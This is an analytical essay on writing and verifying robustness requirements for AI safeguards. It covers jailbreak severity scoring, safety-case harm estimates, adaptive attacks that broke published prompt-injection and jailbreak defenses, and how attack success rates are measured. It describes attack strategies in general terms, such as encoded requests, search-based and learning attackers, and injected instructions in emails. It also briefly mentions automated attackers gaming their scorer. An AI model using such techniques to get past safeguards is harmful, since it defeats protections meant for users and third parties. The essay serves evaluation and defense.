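The requirement includes an expert test because random search provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. The third item limits the reuse of jailbreaks. A tester can check it only with a working jailbreak, so the developer may have to switch off one filter for the test.

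Verifying a high minimum cost of attack is expensive. Under the rule behind FAR.AI's bound, a tester who finds no jailbreak can claim a minimum cost of only about a third of what the search cost. Showing that a jailbreak costs at least $10,000 to find would take about $30,000 of unsuccessful attempts in each domain, and a minimum of $1 million would take about $3 million.

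## The case for limiting what a jailbreak gives an attacker

The main argument for writing requirements in terms of consequences is that a jailbreak matters only for the harm it makes possible. An attacker who spends $14,200 to find one gains nothing if a search engine gives the same help for free. A requirement should therefore limit how much capability a jailbreak adds, and allow harmless ones. In its early evaluations, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, similarly compared what bad actors could do with an AI system to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search.

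A requirement that counts every bypass can also penalize developers for being cautious. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. Someone who gets such a request through has jailbroken the model but gained nothing dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. If every bypass counted, each subject a developer added to the margin would create another way to fail. The developer could improve its chances of passing by narrowing the margin, which would let more harmful requests through.

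### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output with many false leads scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort through it.
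- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill that counts here is skill with language models, since hacking skill comes under capability gain.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

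The reviewer adds up the scores, and the total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless database attack from common tutorials.

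Adding the scores is reasonable if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, but it lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four axes, even though the first could give an expert a way into a major software product. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the final rating but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer can't fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with other open findings. A supplier can still argue for lower scores on the individual axes, but it can't have the total reduced afterwards.

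The discoverability axis has the awkward side effect that a developer could get a lower rating by having the finder sign a nondisclosure agreement. The rating would have to go up again if someone else posted the same technique.

### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner now detects it, and the finding is rated CJS-0.

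Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable 5's filters should block. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and in principle allows searches for the rest because defenders need those searches. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice later.

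But a developer's rating then depends on its competitors. If one company releases a very capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking every other company's model falls, and those companies can all relax their safeguards and still comply. The lower ratings are accurate for each developer separately, since blocking a request does little good when the attacker can use another model. However, if all developers act on this reasoning, none has a reason to be the first to improve.

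The reasoning becomes circular if the baseline includes what other models do when jailbroken. Suppose models A and B can both be jailbroken to write the same malware, and no other tool can write it. A's developer could claim that its jailbreak adds nothing because B's is available, and B's developer could say the same about A. For other hosted models, a requirement's baseline should therefore include only what they do without a jailbreak. Open-weight models are a harder case, but once people have copies with the safeguards removed, nobody can take the ability away, so it probably belongs in the baseline.

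A buyer could also freeze the baseline by listing the tools available on a certain date and updating the list once a year. The supplier would then know its obligations in advance, but between updates the product might have to refuse work that a new free scanner already does.

### Writing a requirement with the scale

"No open finding above CJS-2" is a short requirement, but the parties have to define most of its words. For a coding assistant, a buyer could write the following, with illustrative numbers:

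1. No confirmed jailbreak of version 4.1 rated above CJS-2 shall stay open for more than 72 hours after the developer receives the report. A jailbreak is open until it succeeds in fewer than 1% of 500 attempts.
2. A reviewer whom both parties have accepted shall score each jailbreak within 24 hours, measuring capability gain against the tools on a list dated 1 March.
3. Before delivery, five independent experts shall each spend 40 hours looking for jailbreaks. The reviewer shall score everything they find, and no finding above CJS-2 may be open on the delivery date.

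Without the third item, a supplier could comply because nobody had looked for jailbreaks. Unlike a single deadline for all jailbreaks, this requirement lets the supplier assign its staff to the serious ones. Anthropic plans to work similarly, and promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class. The scale covers only cyber misuse, so a buyer worried about chemical or biological weapons would need another scale.

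The reviewer's freedom to raise a rating makes the verdict less predictable. Anthropic's list of reasons for doing so is explicitly open-ended, so a supplier could fail on grounds it could not have anticipated. A contract could make the list exhaustive and require the reviewer to give written reasons.

The rating also leaves out where the buyer uses the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The article compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies long set repair deadlines using CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity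 agency CISA has since replaced the mandates based on those scores with a different framework. A buyer could avoid the same mistake by having the reviewer score each jailbreak for the buyer's deployment.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four axes that largely overlap with Anthropic's but include "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content a model outputs. This score doesn't change when competitors release new tools, but it can be high for information that anyone could look up.

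### Who does the scoring

Developers currently grade the severity of jailbreaks reported to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. FAR.AI finds that developers dispute its severity ratings, even though it has contacts at many of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often it did so.

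CNAS would give the job to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. This would stop developers from grading themselves, but in a case like Fable 5's the government would be judging a dispute it was involved in. Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry body such as the software security group OWASP. The article's author helped found OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

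Capability gain is one of the easier axes for an outsider to check, because a reviewer can give the same task to other models and compare the results. Anthropic did this for the Amazon finding, and anyone with the report could repeat it. The reviewer needs to see the finding, so the contract should ensure that no nondisclosure agreement prevents this.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. To limit the harm from a whole product, a developer has to estimate how many people would attack it and how successful they would be.

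Under the AI Security Institute's 2025 principles, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and justifies a conclusion. The institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or review the developer's. The principles set no pass mark, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could add one.

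A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this example, the developer argues that its assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths or dollars per year. The attackers have little experience in the field and less than $30,000, and only efforts of more than two weeks count as attempts. The method has three stages.

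First, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people the developer pays to attack its product) tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for them after a given time.

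Second, the developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that are easier to test separately. For example, it tells testers when it would have closed their accounts, but leaves the accounts open so the search can continue. It then adds time to their record, based on how long another team needs to get around the identity checks.

Third, the developer puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which combines the chance that a novice succeeds after a given amount of work with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with an assistant whose safeguards slow attackers down. The added harm is the third risk minus the first.

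Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack, each success does $100 million of damage, and the safeguards delay every attacker by five months. These numbers are invented.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attackers | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 15 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 4% | 20% | 11% |
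| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 3.30 | 0.70 |

An attacker with six months loses five of them to the safeguards, and so does no better than someone who has an unprotected assistant for one month. The unprotected assistant adds 2.95 successes a year, or $295 million of damage, while the protected one adds 0.35, or $35 million. If T is $50 million, the protected assistant passes.

Five months is far longer than the delays testers have reported, such as the six hours that the institute's specialists needed for GPT-5.5. With a six-hour delay, the added damage in the example would still be almost $295 million. Novices would probably take longer than specialists, but Clymer and colleagues use a red team more skilled than the attackers so that the estimate is cautious. A developer with results like these would therefore have to base most of its safety case on closing accounts and repairing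 jailbreaks quickly.

The example safety case includes both. The developer updates its models and filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also keeps testing after release, and must act before the estimated risk reaches T. Clymer and colleagues assume, as a placeholder, that a fix could take a month, so the developer forecasts risk a month ahead, including what the risk would be if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

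Developers have not fully adopted this approach. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but not a full safety case.

### Whether a jailbroken model is less capable

A jailbreak could do less harm if disguising a request also made the model worse at answering it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on this loss, which Nikolić and colleagues named the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. Nikolić's team tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku with mathematics and biology questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack.

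Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, and applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mainly in biology. Because the questions were harmless, they could compare a model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker might.

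The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it outscored an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark. Stronger models lost less partly because many of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and stronger models are better at decoding it.

The averages include many jailbreaks that Anthropic's filters would have stopped. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that the UK institute announced in February, got 92–100% of them past the filter and reduced accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5% (2% for Opus 4.6 at its highest setting). Some elaborate codes got 52–92% past the filter but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely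 got through. An attacker would choose the technique that works and reduces accuracy least, so a requirement should use the 2% figure rather than the 7.7%.

The loss may be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average when it worked as an agent under some of the jailbreaks. Small losses at each step could add up to a loss of roughly this size. If a jailbreak made each step 7.7% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing ten independent steps in a row would fall by about 55%. This is a reason to test agents separately, particularly for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

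The study covers only Anthropic's models and assumes that jailbreaks reduce capability equally on harmless and harmful questions. Still, Anthropic would benefit from showing that jailbreaks severely weaken its models, and its researchers found the opposite. They recommend that safety cases not rely on a loss of capability unless someone has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Clymer and colleagues' grading scale can measure this loss because it compares each answer with the one the unprotected model would have given.

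### How uncertain the harm estimates are

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the right numbers to use. If 150 people a year attempted the attack in the example instead of 100, the protected assistant would add $52.5 million of damage and fail the requirement. No one can count would-be attackers that accurately, and Clymer and colleagues rely partly on expert surveys for their model's inputs. A supplier and a buyer could each hire reputable experts and reach opposite conclusions about whether the assistant passes.

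Supporters can reply that the other kinds of requirement depend on the same guesses implicitly. A buyer who accepts a 1% attack success rate has presumably decided that the resulting harm is tolerable, based on some view of how many people will attack and what they could do. With an explicit model, a critic can at least see which assumption to dispute. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also advises developers to revisit their assumptions as threats and capabilities change.

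A buyer can remove some of the uncertainty by limiting a ratio instead of an amount. In the example, the safeguards prevent about 88% of the damage that the unprotected assistant would add. This percentage stays the same whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000, and whether a successful attack does $1 million or $1 billion of damage, as long as the mix of patient and impatient attackers doesn't change. "The safeguards shall prevent at least 85% of the added harm" is therefore easier to verify than a limit in dollars. But it would allow a more dangerous model to do more damage, since the remaining 15% would be a share of a larger total. The buyer would still need a rough estimate of that total to decide whether 85% is enough.

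## Do results on known attacks hold against attackers who adapt?

If a product blocks 99% of a fixed set of published jailbreaks, supporters of static tests can argue that the set is a fair sample of what the product will face, because most attackers copy what they find online. Copying can be enough, as FAR.AI found when an old jailbreak from social media worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed set like the one MLCommons uses also tests every product against the same attacks. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) call for standardized benchmarks partly because results are otherwise hard to compare, although they suspect that automated attacks overstate robustness.

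Many researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make models fail, think the 99% figure provides almost no information about the defense. A serious attacker will adapt the attack to a new defense, so the tester has to do the same.

Their view comes from years of work, mostly on image classifiers, in which researchers repeatedly published defenses with good test results and others broke them with attacks designed for those defenses. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests by their own inventors, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences, using techniques that were already well known. Many of the inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. A supplier's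 statement that it ran "adaptive tests" is therefore weak evidence by itself.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere repeated the exercise for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses were of four kinds:

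- Prompting defenses (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add markers or instructions to what the model reads.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) try to detect malicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

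Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent act against its own user. The evidence about jailbreaks is therefore narrower than the total of twelve broken defenses suggests.

Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attacker. One was a language model that was given a description of how the defense worked and learned from its own results, over 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample. Another was an automated search that repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. When the defense was a filter, the search also had access to the filter's confidence score. They used a third automated method, which needs access to the model's internal calculations, only on RPO. More than 500 human attackers also competed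 for $20,000 in prizes, without knowing whether a defense was present.

The learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring system instead of breaking the defense.

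They also tested seven of the defenses on the same agent tasks. The table compares a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark to the automated search, for agents built on two models:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
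| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defense. All eight setups would have scored perfectly on a static test, but the search broke them between 47% and 81% of the time. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by nearly half.

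Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how efficiently. Even so, the median successful search against the defended Gemini agents took only 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense.

Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares a whole crowd with one automated run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competition also provides some evidence that the defenses help. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked on an undefended Gemini agent and only 0.4% worked on the same agent with MELON, so MELON made attacks much harder but did not stop them all.

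### Later tests, and the defenses that have held

Later studies mostly agree that static tests overstate how well defenses work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against a group of defenses that includes PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, all of which had looked strong on static attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the attacks in Nasr's study are hard to reproduce because they often involved a person. Their own attacker is automatic and much weaker. It has six rounds, no information about which defense is in place, and only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. It still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

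Some of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues tested held up, including Progent, CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. If a user asks for a summary of some emails, for example, the defense might not let the agent send money, whatever the emails say. Progent and ROPE reduced ordinary performance by at most seven percentage points, while CaMeL reduced it more than any other defense on four of the five models. Ma and some of the same colleagues also built ROPE, so its result needs an independent check. Progent has had a small one. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack they wrote for it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one attack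 template.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which restrict a model's actions, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. So the study doesn't show that every kind of defense breaks. But restricting actions does little against a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user and the harm is in the answer itself.

The best results for jailbreak defenses are reported by their inventors. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models to process a disguised request internally as they would the plain one. A learning attacker that broke the undefended models nearly every time almost never succeeded against three of the five trained models. This is promising, but most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their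 inventors' adaptive tests. Circuit Breakers, another defense, also works on a model's internal processing. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how other researchers reached 100% success against it by making three changes to an attack from its original evaluation.

Anthropic's filters have faced much more human effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on its final system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program had also failed to do this against an earlier version. But experts outside the program, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for that version, meaning jailbreaks that consistently work on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The earlier version could therefore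 have passed or failed a test depending on whom the tester recruited.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compares static and adaptive jailbreaks on recent commercial models, using 7,826 attacker goals:

| Model | Fixed disguises | One-shot persuasion | Adaptive tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 3.00% | 8.52% |
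| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 7.63% | 8.75% |

The disguises include codes and role-play templates. In one-shot persuasion, a model rewords the request without getting feedback, while the tree search revises its prompts after seeing the replies. The first column counts attempts, with six disguises per goal, so it understates how many goals the disguises worked on. But even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had been on a different goal, the disguises would have worked on only 1% of the goals. A buyer who saw only the results for fixed disguises would badly underestimate the risk from an automated attacker that adapts.

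An adaptive attacker isn't always stronger, though. In *False Floors* (2026), a fixed template succeeded 70.3% of the time across five models. An attacker who was adaptive only in the loose sense of trying several templates first, then picking one to use on all five models, succeeded 70.2% of the time.

### Monitoring, bans and repair

Developers can reply that laboratory attacks don't face many of the protections around a real product. Franco did not model production filters or monitoring, and expects them to reduce the attack's success. Nasr's search could fail hundreds of times without getting an account banned, but a developer might notice the failures, ban the user and block the technique before it spread.

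How much this helps depends on how quickly the developer acts. If it closes an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker who succeeds at the median query count for Gemini would use up two accounts against Spotlighting and five against PIGuard. That is a small obstacle if new accounts are easy to open. Closing accounts after two failures would be a bigger obstacle, but it would also shut out many innocent users. Account closures don't protect open-weight models.

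Repairing a defense works better against copied jailbreaks than against attackers who adapt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that once a defense changes, an adaptive attack is one that takes the new version into account. Replaying the old attack after a repair is therefore a static test. To test adaptive attacks, the tester needs to let the attacker try again against the repaired defense.

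These arguments justify testing the complete product with its monitoring switched on, but not returning to a fixed list of attacks, because a fixed list doesn't measure monitoring or repair either.

### Specifying the adaptive attacker

Two adaptive tests can give very different results. With PIGuard in place, Nasr's search succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Ma's attacker succeeded 4.6% of the time on the related Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks differed, but so did the feedback the attackers received and their budgets. A requirement only that the test be "adaptive" would allow either one.

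For a hosted product, the requirement could include clauses like these, with illustrative numbers:

| Matter | Clause |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The tester shall receive a description of every safeguard, including its prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights. |
| Feedback | The tester shall see each reply and whether a filter blocked it, but no confidence scores. |
| Rounds | The tester may make 200 attempts per attacker goal and revise the attack after each one. |
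| Practice | The tester may practice on any public model, but not on a private copy of the product. |
| People | Three people who have each jailbroken a comparable product shall take part, alongside an automated search. |
| Bans | The developer shall apply its normal account rules. The tester may open ten replacement accounts. |
| Tuning | The tester shall develop the attack against this product, and shall first show that the same method works on a named reference model. |

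The knowledge clause follows *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), whose attacker knows a defense's mechanism, prompts and decision rules but not its weights. Against MELON on a Llama model, Nasr's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it. A product that is safe only while its design stays secret is a poor purchase, because descriptions leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. The same reasons answer a supplier's objection that real attackers wouldn't have the description.

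The number of rounds can matter even more. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive prompt injection tool succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Nasr's search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a test that allows 200 queries would catch most of what that method can find, but another method might keep improving for longer.

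Letting testers practice on an exact copy of the product would largely defeat the purpose of limiting their attempts, so the buyer should allow it only if real attackers could get a copy too, as they can with an open-weight model. Practicing on a different model may be of little use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. A tester who developed attacks only on a substitute model could therefore pass a product that attacks developed on the product itself would break.

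The requirement specifies human attackers because Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and because the human competitors in Nasr's study collectively outdid the automated search. Automated attackers have improved since 2020, but they vary in quality. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models write better attacks, and that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write them. The last clause includes a reference model to help reveal an incompetent attacker. If the method can't break a model that others have broken, its failure to break the product is little evidence that the product is robust.

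The tuning clause also matters when a buyer compares products. *RATION* (2026), which introduces a defense for agents, tunes its attacks only to that defense and warns that the results may understate how vulnerable the competing defenses are. If a tester can't adapt the attack to one of the products, the report should name that product, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for the one defense it could not test this way.

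### What would settle the disagreement

Static tests would be good enough for choosing between products if they ranked them the same way adaptive tests do, but the evidence so far is mixed. For the seven defenses in the table from Nasr and colleagues, the rank correlation between scores under the fixed attack and the search is 0.74 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.34 and 0.20 on the two other models with usable results. It can't be calculated for GPT-5 Mini because every static score is zero. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank defenses, and with only seven of them, a few close results could change these figures considerably.

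In Franco's study, one-shot persuasion and tree search ranked all three models in the same order, and Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every type of attack. But the size of the gaps depended on the attack. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search worked only 1.7 times as often. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have affected both comparisons.

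Shah and colleagues compared their training method with an alternative on the model GPT-OSS-20B. On one benchmark of static attacks, their method allowed 29.6% of attacks and the alternative allowed 4.4%. Against the learning attacker, the order reversed, with their method allowing 37.0% and the alternative 57.4%. The adaptive test used a different benchmark, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the reversal.

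The choice of static attacks can also change the ranking. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on average and half never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. A static test would probably come closer to what an adaptive attacker achieves if it reported the most successful attack on each goal instead of the average.

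A proper study would run the same static set on perhaps twenty complete products, then attack each one separately under clauses like those above. A rank correlation above 0.9 between the static and adaptive results would be a strong argument for using the cheaper static test to compare products. Using the static test to set a pass mark as well would require its score to predict the adaptive success rate itself, not just the ranking. Until someone shows that it does, a buyer can reasonably reject a product for failing a static test but shouldn't accept one just for passing it.

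Developers have some of the data needed to determine whether most real attackers use known techniques. They could publish what share of the successful jailbreaks they detect use techniques already in public collections. This figure would probably overstate the true share, because known techniques are the easiest to detect, but a low figure would still seriously weaken the case for static tests.

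## Can reported attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates for the same model can differ widely even if both are correct. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports two tests of prompt injection in coding tasks. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. An attacker trained on the scenarios used in its test succeeded on 9.26% of individual attempts. Part of the gap comes from the stronger attacker, but the tests also used different scenarios and counted success differently. If a contract capped the rate at 1%, the supplier would pass with the first figure and fail with the second.

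### When two rates estimate the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to the results of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors care about the difference because they expect it to hold for future patients, so the percentages are estimates of survival in a wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new drug and three years for the old one, no sample size would make the comparison valid.

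A jailbreak test estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on the definition of success, the population of attacker goals from which the tester samples, conditions such as the attacker's access and budget, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two attack success rates is justified if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

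Their main example fails the first condition. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that changes only the settings a model uses to pick its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, and that an older attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But the new attack drew 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one for the judge. GCG drew one response per goal. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one that is. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

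Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random). The chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a request with a small chance on each try is likely to succeed at least once in 49.

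Giving an elaborate attack more attempts than the plain request can make the attack look more useful than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per goal but sending the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges weren't identical. As a control, a tester should repeat the plain request as often as the attack.

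Chu's test also has a problem with the second condition, because some of its 160 "harmful" requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and concluded that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy at the time. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A product could fail such a test by answering ordinary questions properly. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also doubtful, since test designers rarely check that requests about different subjects are equally hard to get answered.

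### Counting attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single attempts, averaged over all goals. If every goal has the same chance *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. But the average would also be 1% if the attack always worked on 1% of goals and never on the rest, and then more attempts would not raise the success rate.

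| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One goal in 10 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One goal in 100 always falls, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If attempts don't influence each other, the true figure lies between the top and bottom rows. An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than the top row shows. The success rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to work out the rate for a hundred.

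Real models tend to fall between the extremes. A single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 has a 4.7% success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a measured rate of 63% for a hundred attempts, but the rate would be 99% if every goal had the same chance of success on each attempt.

In the coding test of Fable 5.1, the trained attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40, but it failed in nine. Whether a report counts successful attempts or broken scenarios also affects how far apart two models seem. The attacker succeeded on about 3.5 times as many attempts against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but it broke only slightly more scenarios, 31 compared with 27.

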